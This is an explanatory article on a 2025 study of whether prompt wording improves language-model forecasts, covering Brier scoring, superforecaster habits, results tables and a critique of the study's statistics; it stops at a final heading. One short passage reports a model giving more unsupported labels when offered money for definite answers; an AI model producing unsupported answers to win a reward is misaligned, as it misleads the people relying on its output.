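# Prompt engineering and the accuracy of language-model forecasts: the 2025 study by Schoenegger, Jones, Tetlock and Mellers

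## How language models make forecasts, and why prompts seemed worth testing

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of future events by weighing evidence, rather than by extending a series of past numbers. Governments and companies use it for questions with little usable data, such as whether a ceasefire will hold. In recent years, researchers have tried to get such probabilities from large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, which are trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what text comes next. A prompt is the text a person gives the model, and prompt engineering means wording it to get better answers.

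In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested whether prompt engineering improves a model's forecasts. The team included Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, psychologists known for their research on unusually accurate human forecasters. Across two experiments, they compared 55 prompts with a one-sentence control. They concluded that wording improves accuracy little or not at all, and that a few prompts reduce it.

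### Asking a model for a probability

The control prompt is minimal. It contains a request for "a probabilistic estimate expressed between 0% and 100%", an instruction to reply in the format "Forecast: X%", and then the question, such as whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea before the end of 2024. The model replies with a line of text, and the researchers extract the number.

The model generates that number piece by piece, like the rest of its text. Everything earlier in the conversation can shift the number, including the instructions and any reasoning the model has already written, which is the basic reason to expect a prompt's wording to matter. For example, a prompt that asks for arguments first changes the text that comes before the number.

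Prompting is also likely to have limits, because a model without a search tool has only the question and what it learned in training, which stops at a cut-off date. Researchers test models on questions that resolved after that date, so they can look up the answers but the model can't have seen them. An instruction to think harder can at best help the model use what it has already learned, and can't give it more recent news.

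### Scoring the answers

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome. The outcome o counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so for N forecasts p:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25, so any forecaster with some knowledge should average less than that.

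Suppose the true probability of an event is q and the forecaster says p. With probability q the score is (1 − p)², and with probability 1 − q it is p². Weighting the two and rearranging gives the expected score:

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is the unpredictability of the event itself, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the penalty for being off. It is zero only when p = q, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe (statisticians call such a score strictly proper). If an event has a true probability of 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21. Saying 90% worsens that to 0.25, the same as saying 50%, and saying 99% worsens it to about 0.29. A prompt that makes a model bolder without making it better informed can therefore make it score worse than if it had answered 50%. The formula also helps with interpreting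 small differences, since a forecaster who is ten percentage points off on every question has an expected average score just 0.01 worse than a perfect forecaster's.

Scores on a limited set of questions also depend partly on luck. If a researcher tested 37 prompts that had no effect, each at the usual 5% level, about two would look significant by chance (37 × 0.05 = 1.85). A multiple-comparison correction sets a stricter standard to allow for this. The 2025 study used the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank. If only one of 37 prompts stands out, it needs a p-value below about 0.0014 to count as significant.

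### The habits of superforecasters

A superforecaster is someone with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, where participants assign probabilities to the same events and organisers score them afterwards. In tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, Mellers, Tetlock and their collaborators found that some people consistently beat their peers and that certain habits were associated with accuracy. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) describes several of these habits in terms simple enough to give to a language model.

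The best-known forecasting technique is to start from the base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened in the past. To estimate the chance of a major hurricane this year, a forecaster first looks at how frequent major hurricanes have been, then adjusts for this year's conditions. The order matters because people tend to give too much weight to the details of the case in front of them.

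Another habit is to break a question into steps. To become US president, a person has to run, win a party's nomination, win the election and stay healthy throughout. If each of these four steps looks 80% likely given the ones before, the chance of all four is only 41%, which is easy to miss when judging the question as a whole. Superforecasters also argue both sides, even when one outcome seems nearly certain, because people building a case for one outcome tend to overlook evidence for the other.

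Habits like these can be described in a sentence or two of plain English, so they can be written into a prompt. Researchers had already found that asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers on reasoning problems, and that telling it to act as an expert could also help. Changing a prompt also costs much less than retraining a model or building a search system around it, and existing forecasting systems could use a better prompt immediately.

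The tournament findings may not apply to language models. They are largely correlations among people, and the case for using base rates rests on the human tendency to give vivid details too much weight. Only a test could show whether a language model has the same tendency, and whether telling it to consult base rates makes it recall the right ones.

### Prompts in early forecasting systems

For a while, researchers used superforecaster prompts without testing them. In *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* (2023), Schoenegger and Park entered OpenAI's GPT-4 in a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus that ran from July to October 2023. Their prompt told the model to act as a superforecaster and to consider base rates, comparison classes and reasons for and against. On 23 yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 had a Brier score of 0.20, where lower is better, against 0.07 for the median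 of the human crowd. Its score was not statistically distinguishable from the 0.25 it would have received for answering 50% every time. Because the model was given only one prompt, there was no way to tell whether the advice in it had improved the forecasts, worsened them or had no effect.

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, first released in February 2024, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues put 31 questions to twelve models and took the median answer to each. These medians had a Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.19 for a crowd of 925 human forecasters, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second study, they gave GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 a much longer prompt. In it they explained the Brier score, told the model to begin with base rates and adjust for the latest news, warned against over-adjusting, and listed Tetlock's ten commandments of superforecasting, from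 "Triage" to "Master the error-balancing bicycle".

The long prompt brought no visible gain. GPT-4 scored 0.17 with it and 0.15 with the first study's shorter prompt, while Claude 2 scored 0.22 and 0.21. The comparison is loose because the long prompt asked for a range instead of a single number and the two studies pooled repeated runs differently. Information clearly did help. When the researchers showed the models the human crowd's median forecast, GPT-4 improved to 0.14 and Claude 2 to 0.15.

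In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, also from February 2024, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) chose their prompts by testing them. They wrote five short prompts that asked directly for a number and four "scratchpad" prompts that had the model write out its considerations first. They tested each prompt on 200 validation questions, kept separate from the final test, and averaged the scores over 14 models. The short prompts ranged from 0.246 to 0.279, a sizeable spread, although many of these models were little better than guessing and some were worse. The scratchpad prompts scored so similarly that the researchers chose the one that led to the fewest refusals. On the test questions, the best model, a version of GPT-4, scored 0.208 with the chosen short prompt and 0.209 with the chosen scratchpad prompt.

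Their full system searched for news, summarised it, collected several forecasts and averaged them. They tried 15 reasoning prompts for it and kept the best three. The top prompt reads like a summary of superforecasting advice. It tells the model to rephrase the question, argue for and against, weigh the arguments, then check for over- or underconfidence and consider base rates. The system also used a model that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on forecasts that had beaten the human crowd. The full system scored 0.179, against 0.149 for the crowd.

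Halawi and colleagues removed parts of their system in turn to see where the gain came from. Without fine-tuning, the score worsened to 0.186. Without the news search as well, it worsened to 0.206, close to the 0.208 of the bare model with its short prompt. The selected reasoning prompts were the main remaining difference, and the 0.002 gap is smaller than the standard error of the baseline score (0.006). They called the improvement from prompting fairly minor, which is consistent with these results.

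### Testing the habits one by one

In June 2024 Pratt and colleagues tested the habits separately. They used Google's PaLM 2, whose training data ended in July 2022, and questions from an internal prediction market where more than 2,000 Google employees traded on future events with play money. The main comparison covered 78 questions open on 1 August 2022. The basic prompt described the event and asked for a probability. For each habit, the researchers chained several prompts. For one habit, for example, the model first listed the sub-events and then used that list to make its forecast.

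| Forecaster | Brier score | Weighted Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 0.122 | 0.196 |
| News headlines | 0.124 | 0.195 |
| Human prediction market | 0.133 | 0.175 |
| Superforecaster prompt from the 2023 tournament | 0.148 | 0.210 |
| Both sides | 0.155 | 0.216 |
| Base rates | 0.156 | 0.254 |
| Average of several personas | 0.171 | 0.186 |
| Breakdown into sub-events | 0.190 | 0.205 |

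By the ordinary Brier score, asking PaLM 2 directly for a probability beat every other strategy and the human market. Pratt and colleagues distrusted this result, with good reason. The published scores imply that only about a quarter of the 78 events happened, and PaLM 2 tended to give low probabilities when it answered straight away. Asking it to write a rationale first raised its probabilities, which worsens the score when most events don't happen, whether or not the reasoning is good. When they also reworded each event as its opposite, the average probabilities for an event and its reverse added up to about 86% instead of 100%.

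To correct for this, they used a weighted score that counts the events that happened and those that didn't as two equal groups. On that measure the human market comes first, the personas overtake the basic prompt, and base rates drop to last place. But the weighted score is also flawed, because it rewards a forecaster for acting as if half of all events happen, even though a good base rate here would not be half. So the experiment offers no evidence that the habits help PaLM 2, and rather weak evidence that they damage its judgment. It does show that comparisons between prompts can mislead, since a prompt can score better or worse merely because it moves all the forecasts up or down. Models also don't always lean in the same direction. The twelve models in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* leaned towards Yes, with an average forecast of 57% on questions of which 45% resolved Yes.

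### Good advice and bad advice

Another experiment gave the superforecasting prompt to an AI assistant that people consulted while making forecasts. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, recruited 1,152 participants online and analysed data from 991. Participants predicted six quantities, including a stock index, the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea and the computing power of the Bitcoin network. One group's assistant used GPT-4-Turbo with a prompt built around the ten commandments. A second group's assistant used the same model with a prompt that told it to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group's assistant used an older, weaker model and was instructed not to give forecasts.

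Error here was the distance between the prediction and the true value, rescaled to make the questions comparable. It averaged 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the superforecasting assistant (24% lower) and 0.64 with the deliberately bad assistant (28% lower). The difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

One question, about Bitcoin, had a disproportionate effect on the results. Many participants guessed the figure far too low, possibly because they confused it with the price of a bitcoin, and the overconfident assistant happened to push people towards much higher numbers. In the published version, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) report that without this question the gains are 41% for the superforecasting assistant and 29% for the overconfident one. That difference is closer to what one would expect, but the researchers decided to drop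 the question only after seeing the data.

The wording of the instructions changed what the assistants produced. When the researchers asked them the six questions directly, the superforecasting version came closer every time. It missed the migrant figure by 20%, while the overconfident version missed by 471%. But this compares good instructions with deliberately bad ones, so it doesn't show whether good instructions are better than none. A comparison with the control group doesn't show that either, because its model was weaker and gave no numbers.

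### What nobody had compared

By the end of 2024, superforecaster prompts were common in this research, but there was little evidence that they worked. Researchers had put most of their effort into other parts of the system. For *ForecastBench*, a benchmark of questions about future events, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave many models the same scratchpad prompt, and the version with retrieved news only added a line to introduce the articles. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues observed that studies of this kind tend to "only use a single prompt or vary a small set of prompts", partly because each extra prompt multiplies the cost of the experiment. Researchers could therefore have overlooked inexpensive improvements. To look for them, the team dropped the news search and the averaging, kept the questions and models fixed, and varied the wording of the prompts.

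## The two experiments and what each kind of prompt did

In their first experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues put 100 yes-or-no questions to four language models, using 37 prompts and the control. They had published their design and analysis plan in advance. The questions came from the ForecastBench set dated 8 December 2024 and resolved later that month. Some came from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, such as "Will X declare bankruptcy in 2024?" Others came from templates filled in with public data, such as how likely it was that the average temperature at Clermont-Ferrand airport would be higher on 15 December than on 8 December.

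The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Their training data ended between October 2023 and July 2024, months before the questions resolved. Each model made one forecast for each question under each prompt, at a temperature of 0, which minimizes randomness in the output. That should have produced 15,200 forecasts, but 419 are missing, many of them because one prompt allowed the model to abstain.

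The models had no search tool, and the prompts contained only the question and the instructions. *ForecastBench* also supplies background text, resolution criteria and, for questions built from data, a recent value of the quantity. Someone who knew that 8 December had been unusually warm in Clermont-Ferrand would expect a cooler day a week later, but without that figure it is hard to do much better than 50%. The printed prompts don't state the date of the forecast either, so GPT-4o's forecast on the question about X could not reflect that eleven months of 2024 had already passed without a bankruptcy.

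It is therefore not surprising that the models did poorly. Averaged over all prompts, their Brier scores ranged from 0.208 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.227 for Llama, not far below the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

### How the prompts scored

The researchers took their prompts from work on language models, on human forecasting and on judgment more generally. Before collecting data, they sorted the prompts into four types: unguided reflection, frameworks (a method to follow), information (supplied or requested) and incentives. They also classified each prompt by "cognitive mode", meaning whether it encouraged analysis, intuition, comparison with similar cases or the weighing of opposing views.

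These categories explain little of the difference in how well the prompts worked. The six prompts based on comparison with similar cases improved the Brier score by an average of 0.009, compared with 0.003 to 0.005 for the other three modes. The two prompts that clearly made forecasts worse differ in both type and mode.

The table gives the average difference from control for some of the prompts. A negative number means the prompt helped. The last column shows how far the forecasts were from 50% on average, in percentage points.

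| Prompt | Difference from control | Mean forecast | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-Based Reasoning | −0.019 | 42.7% | 15.2 |
| Base Rate First | −0.016 | 42.8% | 15.9 |
| Chain of Thought | −0.016 | 43.5% | 17.2 |
| Pros & Cons | −0.014 | 44.8% | 15.2 |
| Premortem | −0.013 | 46.9% | 15.4 |
| Echo | −0.011 | 44.6% | 13.8 |
| Superforecasting Persona (short) | −0.006 | 45.3% | 17.1 |
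| Control | – | 45.3% | 13.4 |
| Emotional Prompt | 0.000 | 46.1% | 13.4 |
| Tipping | +0.002 | 45.8% | 16.0 |
| Self-Consistency | +0.005 | 47.9% | 16.3 |
| Bayesian Reasoning | +0.025 | 47.6% | 19.9 |
| Propose-Evaluate-Select | +0.028 | 47.0% | 17.5 |

The best result came from a simple prompt, Frequency-Based Reasoning, which has the model estimate in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur and then give its probability. Base Rate First instructs the model to start from the historical frequency of similar events and adjust for the details of the case. More elaborate versions of the same idea helped less. Having the model weigh several comparison groups improved the score by 0.009, and having it think of a single similar event improved it by 0.007.

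Chain of Thought, the standard instruction to reason step by step and explain each stage, did as well as Base Rate First. Step-Back, which has the model first state a general principle that could guide its reasoning, did almost as well (−0.015). Breaking a question into parts helped when the model divided the time left into periods (−0.013), but not when it divided the outcome into contributing events (+0.002).

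Prompts that asked the model to argue both sides usually helped a little. Pros & Cons has the model list reasons for and against. Premortem has it imagine that the event has happened, then that it hasn't, and explain each outcome. Premortem improved the score by 0.013, even though it sets both scenes "one year from now" and the questions resolved within weeks. An imagined conversation between two people called Alex and Morgan, one arguing for yes and one for no, made the score slightly worse (+0.004).

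The short superforecaster persona tells the model that it is a highly accurate superforecaster, known for well-calibrated predictions. It gained 0.006, less than several prompts that contain no forecasting advice. Echo, which has the model repeat the question before answering, gained 0.011. Telling the model to take a deep breath gained 0.009, and having it rephrase the question gained 0.013. Perhaps any extra text before the forecast helps slightly. The control forecasts may also have been slightly less accurate than usual by chance, which would make every other prompt look better, since the researchers compared all of them with the same control forecasts.

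### Tips and emotional appeals

Emotional appeals changed the model's accuracy by amounts that round to zero. In one prompt, the researchers told it that the forecast was very important to the user's career, and in another they begged it not to let them down.

The tipping prompt was a poor test of whether payment helps. It offers $100 for "a perfect forecast (0% or 100%)" and deducts $2 for each percentage point away from those extremes, so a forecast of 50% earns nothing. On a literal reading, the payment depends only on how extreme the forecast is, not on whether it turns out to be right, so any answer of 0% or 100% earns the full tip. The forecasts moved somewhat further from 50% than under the control prompt, but the score barely changed. To reward accuracy, the tip would have to depend on the outcome, for example through the Brier score. In another prompt, the researchers told the model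 they would use the Brier score but offered no money, and this made no difference either (+0.002).

More recent models can respond strongly to a badly designed reward. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) describes a labelling task in which the model GPT-5.6 Luna could reply that the text didn't contain enough information. Offering money for definite answers raised the share of unsupported occupation labels from 17.0% to 29.3%.

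### Why two prompts did harm

The Bayesian prompt tells the model to start with a prior probability based on historical data or general knowledge, then update it with each new piece of information using Bayes' rule, the formula for how much evidence should change a probability. The Propose-Evaluate-Select prompt tells the model to write five candidate answers with reasons, assess the strengths and weaknesses of each, and select the most promising. In the main analysis, only these two prompts produced results that differed significantly from the control.

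Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the Bayesian prompt led to "superficial mimicry" of Bayesian updating by models that lack the ability to do it properly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives this some support, finding that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence in a conversation. However, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Atkinson, 2025) finds that larger models are more consistent with the rule. Better updating may not be enough to improve forecasts, since improvements in updating did not reliably lead to better predictions in the simulations reported in *BayesBench* (Jiang and Efroni, 2026).

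But poor updating alone doesn't explain why the forecasts became worse than those made without any updating. A more specific explanation is that the prompt moved the forecasts further from 50% without giving the model better information. The average distance from 50% was 19.9 points, the largest for any prompt, compared with 13.4 points for the control.

The wording could easily have this effect. The prompt calls for an update on each new piece of information, but the model receives no new information, so it has to supply its own. Suppose it starts at 50% and thinks of three facts, each of which would double the odds. If the facts are independent, the odds rise to 8 to 1, or 89%. If they are one fact in three forms, the odds should rise only to 2 to 1, or 67%. An 89% forecast for an event with a true probability of 67% has an expected Brier score of 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 for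 a 50% forecast. This explanation is a guess, because the researchers report no analysis of what the models wrote in their reasoning.

Reasoning in general may also make forecasts bolder. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) reports that when a model writes out its reasons before choosing "Yes" or "No", the probabilities it assigns to those two words often move towards 0 or 1. These are not the same as the percentages a model states in its answer, but the 2025 results look similar, in that most of the prompts with the boldest forecasts have the model reason at some length first.

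However, boldness can't fully explain the differences in accuracy. Chain of Thought and Propose-Evaluate-Select moved forecasts about equally far from 50% (17.2 and 17.5 points), but the first improved the score by 0.016 and the second worsened it by 0.028. Across the 37 prompts, the correlation between distance from 50% and the difference in score from control is only 0.35, and it drops to −0.10 without the two harmful prompts.

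The average level of a prompt's forecasts is a better guide to its effect. It has a correlation of 0.67 with the difference from control, or 0.65 without the two harmful prompts, so prompts that lowered the forecasts tended to help. Pratt and colleagues had seen the same pattern with PaLM 2, on questions that mostly resolved No. Schoenegger and colleagues don't state how many of their questions resolved No, but most may well have. A question about whether something will happen in 2024 is still open in December only if the event hasn't happened yet, and the models didn't know how late in the year it was.

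The published figures make it possible to check roughly whether the helpful prompts did more than lower all the forecasts. If the control forecast is c, the new forecast is p and the outcome is o, the Brier score changes by:

(p − o)² − (c − o)² = p² − c² − 2o(p − c)

The last term is zero unless the event happened. The averages of p² and c² follow from the published means and standard deviations, because the average of a set of squared numbers equals the square of their mean plus the square of their standard deviation. The average change in the score is also known, so the only unknown is the total change in the forecasts for events that happened. Subtracting that total from the overall change gives the total for events that didn't happen. The table shows the results in percentage points per 100 questions. They are approximate because the published figures are rounded and a few forecasts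 are missing.

| Prompt | Change on events that happened | Change on events that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Thought | +70 | −250 |
| Base Rate First | +10 | −260 |
| Bayesian Reasoning | +120 | +110 |
| Propose-Evaluate-Select | +20 | +150 |

Chain of Thought and Base Rate First lowered the forecasts on events that didn't happen and left them about the same, or slightly higher, on events that did. So they seem to have helped the models distinguish between the two on these 100 questions. The Bayesian prompt raised the total of the forecasts about as much on events that didn't happen as on events that did. With Propose-Evaluate-Select, almost all of the increase was on events that didn't happen.

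The researchers suggest that Propose-Evaluate-Select confuses models by making them propose and evaluate competing predictions in a single reply. That doesn't fit well with the other results, since Pros & Cons and Premortem also have the model consider both outcomes in one reply, and both improved the score. The difference may be that Propose-Evaluate-Select ends with choosing one answer out of five. The chosen answer keeps whatever error it contains, which averaging several estimates would tend to cancel out, and the "most promising" answer might just be the one with the most convincing story. Self-Consistency, which has the model write three answers and settle on the most consistent one, also did slightly worse than the control.

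### Longer prompts and reasoning models

Prompts in real forecasting systems usually combine several instructions, so the researchers tested 18 longer prompts in Study 2. Ten were compound prompts that combined the instructions that had looked promising in Study 1. Three came from OpenAI and Anthropic tools that write or improve prompts automatically. The other five came from published research on AI forecasting, with small changes to the format and any background information removed.

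The researchers kept the same 100 questions and added two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, which work through a problem in hidden text before they answer. With 18 new prompts and the control, each model should have produced 1,900 forecasts. The paper gives 19,000, apparently a typo, since GPT-4o returned 1,893 with few refusals. Six models would allow 600 comparisons per prompt, but the published averages are based on about 465. The paper gives no Study 2 score for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so its forecasts may not be in the results.

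| Prompt | Difference from control |
|---|---|
| All Human | −0.017 |
| Frequency-Based Reasoning + Chain of Thought | −0.016 |
| All | −0.014 |
| Anthropic's prompt generator | −0.012 |
| OpenAI's prompt generator | −0.011 |
| Superforecasting Persona (long) | −0.010 |
| Base Rate First + Chain of Thought | −0.007 |
| Scratchpad | −0.004 |
| Anthropic's prompt improver | −0.001 |
| Superforecasters' odds-ratio prompt | +0.016 |

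The best prompt, All Human, combines the five promising instructions from research on human judgment: base rates, pros and cons, the premortem, imagined scenarios and the question about 100 similar cases. In Study 1, each of these improved the score by 0.012 to 0.019. If their effects added up, the combination would have improved it by about 0.07. It improved it by 0.017, less than the question about 100 similar cases had alone. Base Rate First and Chain of Thought each improved the score by 0.016 separately, but by 0.007 together. The models differed slightly between the two studies, but there is no sign that adding more instructions helps, even though the researchers had chosen the instructions for their performance on these same questions, which should have favoured the compound prompts.

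The long superforecaster persona is the prompt with the ten commandments that Schoenegger and colleagues had used in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*. It gained 0.010, slightly less than the generic prompts from the automatic generators. The prompt from Anthropic's prompt improver was also detailed, but it scored about the same as the control. It has the model rate the impact of each factor from 1 to 10, combine the ratings and then adjust for possible biases.

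Superforecasters wrote the only prompt that clearly made forecasts less accurate. It has the model state the odds of the event as if taking a bet, think of two or three related statements that would make the event more or less likely, and give new odds supposing each of them is true. The model then gives its final odds.

The prompt leaves out how likely the related statements are. Suppose an event has a 20% chance, and another development, which is 25% likely, would raise that to 60%. The 20% already includes this possibility. A model that averages the two figures gets 40%, which is far too high. If the models mostly generated developments that favour the event, this would explain why their average forecast with this prompt was 50%, compared with 38.4% for the combination of Base Rate First and Frequency-Based Reasoning.

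The superforecasters had also written the prompt for a model that would have more information. The original version in ForecastBench includes background text and retrieved news. With this information, an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.140, almost the same as its 0.139 with a scratchpad prompt and news.

The researchers report that prompts affected the reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, in largely the same way as the other models. Overall, o1 (0.216) and o1-mini (0.217) scored no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.207) or GPT-4o (0.208).

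### What the researchers concluded

Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that prompt engineering has a "minimal to nonexistent effect" on how well language models forecast. They recommend other methods for improving accuracy, such as fine-tuning, better information retrieval and reinforcement learning. But in the same discussion they credit several prompts, particularly those based on established forecasting principles, with "modest yet meaningful accuracy improvements".

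The two statements are hard to reconcile if they are about the size of the effects. In the first round of ForecastBench, superforecasters scored 0.096 and the best model without access to human crowd forecasts scored 0.136. The questions and information there were different, but a gain of 0.019 from one extra sentence in the prompt would be nearly half of that gap. The case for calling the effect nonexistent therefore depends on whether the gains are due to chance.

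## How far the published statistics support the conclusion

Schoenegger and colleagues used two analyses from their published plan to test whether the gains could be due to chance. Both use the difference from control, which is a forecast's Brier score minus the Brier score of the same model's control forecast on the same question.

The simpler analysis is a t-test for each prompt, which divides the average difference by its standard error, a measure of how far an average typically varies by chance. For Frequency-Based Reasoning, the average is −0.019, and the individual differences have a standard deviation of 0.114 across 370 forecasts. The standard error is therefore 0.114/√370, or about 0.006, which puts the average just over three standard errors from zero. Chance would produce a gap that large about once in a thousand tests if the 370 forecasts were independent. But they come from four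 models answering the same 100 questions, and models often make errors on the same questions.

The main analysis, a type of regression called a mixed-effects model, should allow for this. It estimates an average difference for each prompt and also gives every question and every language model its own adjustment. If the control forecasts on one question happened to be terrible, all 37 prompts would look good on that question with all four models. Without an adjustment, this one accident would count as 148 successes.

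The table shows how many prompts had a significant effect at the 5% level.

| | Main analysis, corrected | T-tests, uncorrected | T-tests, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, better | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Study 1, worse | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Study 2, better | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Study 2, worse | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The three helpful prompts whose effects remain significant after correction are Frequency-Based Reasoning, Base Rate First and Step-Back. The Base Rate First result, a single cell of the table, is the only corrected result that supports the abstract's claim of "slight benefits" from base rates. The main analysis of Study 1 doesn't support that claim, and neither does Study 2, where combining Base Rate First with Frequency-Based Reasoning produced a gain of 0.012 that wasn't significant even before correction (p = 0.072).

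### What the main analysis seems to compare

Oddly, the main estimates in each study nearly cancel out. The 37 in Study 1 add up to −0.002, and the 18 in Study 2 add up to +0.002. The raw differences, however, average about −0.005 in Study 1 and −0.008 in Study 2, because most prompts did better than the control.

Each main estimate is also the raw difference plus nearly the same constant.

| Prompt | Raw difference | Main estimate | Shift |
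|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-Based Reasoning (Study 1) | −0.019 | −0.014 | +0.005 |
| Emotional Prompt (Study 1) | 0.000 | +0.004 | +0.004 |
| Propose-Evaluate-Select (Study 1) | +0.028 | +0.033 | +0.005 |
| All Human (Study 2) | −0.017 | −0.009 | +0.008 |
| Base Rate First + Chain of Thought (Study 2) | −0.007 | 0.000 | +0.007 |
| Superforecasters' odds-ratio prompt (Study 2) | +0.016 | +0.023 | +0.007 |

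The only clear exception is the prompt that let models abstain, which has many missing forecasts. Comparing each prompt with the average prompt would produce this pattern, although the paper describes a comparison with the control. The standard errors also suggest a comparison with the average. In the main analysis of Study 1 they are about 0.0055, slightly smaller than the 0.006 typical of the t-tests, but allowing for related answers should make the standard errors of a comparison with the control larger.

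A default setting in common software could explain it. The paper describes testing "estimated marginal means", which the package emmeans calculates in the statistics language R. By default, the package's contrast function compares each group with the average of all groups, according to the manual by Lenth and Piaskowski (2026), *Estimated Marginal Means, aka Least-Squares Means*. Schoenegger and colleagues had already subtracted the control, so they only needed to test each prompt's average against zero. Running the contrast function with its default setting would also have subtracted the average across all prompts. This is an inference from the printed numbers, and checking the researchers' code could settle it.

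If this reading is right, the main analysis compares each prompt with the average prompt, not with the control as the paper intends. If all 37 prompts had improved the score by exactly 0.02, it would have estimated every effect as zero. On the raw averages, 25 of 37 prompts in Study 1 and 17 of 18 in Study 2 did better than the control. Comparing prompts with their average would also make the harmful ones look worse. The superforecasters' odds-ratio prompt is clearly worse than the average prompt, but in the t-tests, which do use the control, its effect is not significant after correction.

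It is unclear whether any helpful prompt would pass a corrected main test against the control. Frequency-Based Reasoning would pass if the standard error were below about 0.0066. The published standard error of 0.0055 meets that condition but is too small for comparisons with the control, because chance errors in the control forecasts cancel out only when prompts are compared with one another.

### The double correction

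The table of main results has a column of p-values and a column of adjusted p-values. The first column seems to be adjusted already, because it doesn't match the z-ratios printed beside it, which give each estimate's distance from zero in standard errors.

Frequency-Based Reasoning has a z-ratio of −2.563, which implies a p-value of about 0.010. This is the third smallest of 37 p-values, so the Benjamini-Hochberg method multiplies it by 37/3, giving 0.128, which is the value in the uncorrected column. Applying the method again to that whole column gives the 0.774 in the adjusted column.

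| Prompt | p implied by z | After one correction | Printed p | Printed adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-Based Reasoning | 0.010 | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0.774 |
| Base Rate First | 0.039 | 0.253 | 0.253 | 0.774 |
| Step-Back | 0.048 | 0.256 | 0.256 | 0.774 |
| Odds-ratio prompt (Study 2) | 0.00003 | 0.0006 | 0.001 | 0.010 |

The emmeans defaults would also explain this. According to Lenth and Piaskowski's manual, the package corrects comparisons with the average using "fdr" by default, which is another name for Benjamini-Hochberg in R. A researcher who didn't notice this could easily apply the correction again.

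The paper states that only two prompts in Study 1 differed significantly "both before and after adjustment", but going by the z-ratios, seven did before adjustment. Four were better (the three in the table and Chain of Thought) and three were worse, including a prompt that warns against round numbers. The double correction matters less than the choice of comparison, because even with a single correction no helpful prompt has a p-value below 0.128, so the corrected conclusion stays the same.

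### How small is negligible?

A non-significant result doesn't show that an effect is negligible. With a standard error of 0.0055, a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.011 either side of the estimate, so a prompt with no measured effect could still improve or worsen the score by 0.01.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the smallest effect an experiment can reliably detect. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.015 here. With a correction for 37 tests, it must be about 0.02, more than the largest gain in either study. If the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, detecting a gain of 0.01 would take around 240 questions for a single prompt and around 500 with the correction.

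A sentence in the prompt that gained 0.01 would equal more than half a year of progress in language models and take almost no effort to add. The best and worst models in Study 1 differed by only 0.019. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, estimates in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that language models improve by about 0.016 a year. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute gives the example of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, which scored 0.117, and a preview version of Grok 4.20, run a year later, which scored 0.102. Those scores come from different questions and adjust for difficulty, so the comparison is rough.

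To show that an effect is negligible, researchers have to say in advance how large an effect would matter, then show that the data rule out an effect of that size. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) takes this approach, fixing its equivalence bounds before the test. If the bound were 0.01, a prompt with a standard error of 0.0055 would pass the usual equivalence test only if its measured effect were within 0.001 of zero. In Study 1, only the two emotional appeals were that close. The results for most of the other prompts are better described as inconclusive than as negligible.

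### One control and related answers

The number of prompts that beat the control in Study 2 is weaker evidence that prompting helps than it looks, because all 18 results share one set of control forecasts and so are far from independent. If they were independent, the chance of at least 17 beating the control by luck would be about 1 in 14,000.

Collecting several forecasts per question, or using several differently worded controls, would have reduced this problem. Miller recommends repeated answers and advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, since a low temperature can turn random variation into a fixed error. For example, a model that gives two answers almost equal probability will produce the same one every time at a temperature of 0, so repeating the question won't show how close the two were.

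Another weakness of the t-tests is that they treat four models' answers to the same question as independent. If the differences for two models on the same question have a correlation of ρ, the standard error should be larger by a factor of about √(1 + 3ρ). At a correlation of 0.03, Base Rate First and Step-Back would no longer be significant after correction, and at 0.06 neither would Frequency-Based Reasoning. The true correlation is probably higher. The main analysis's adjustments for questions and models seem to account for about 14% of the variance in the differences, and if most of that comes from the questions, the correlation is above 0.1. The "slight benefits" from base rates would therefore probably not be significant in a t-test that allowed for related answers.

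The benefits may still be real. Frequency-Based Reasoning and Base Rate First are based on the same idea and had the two largest gains in Study 1, so they are worth testing again on new questions.

### What these questions and models could reveal

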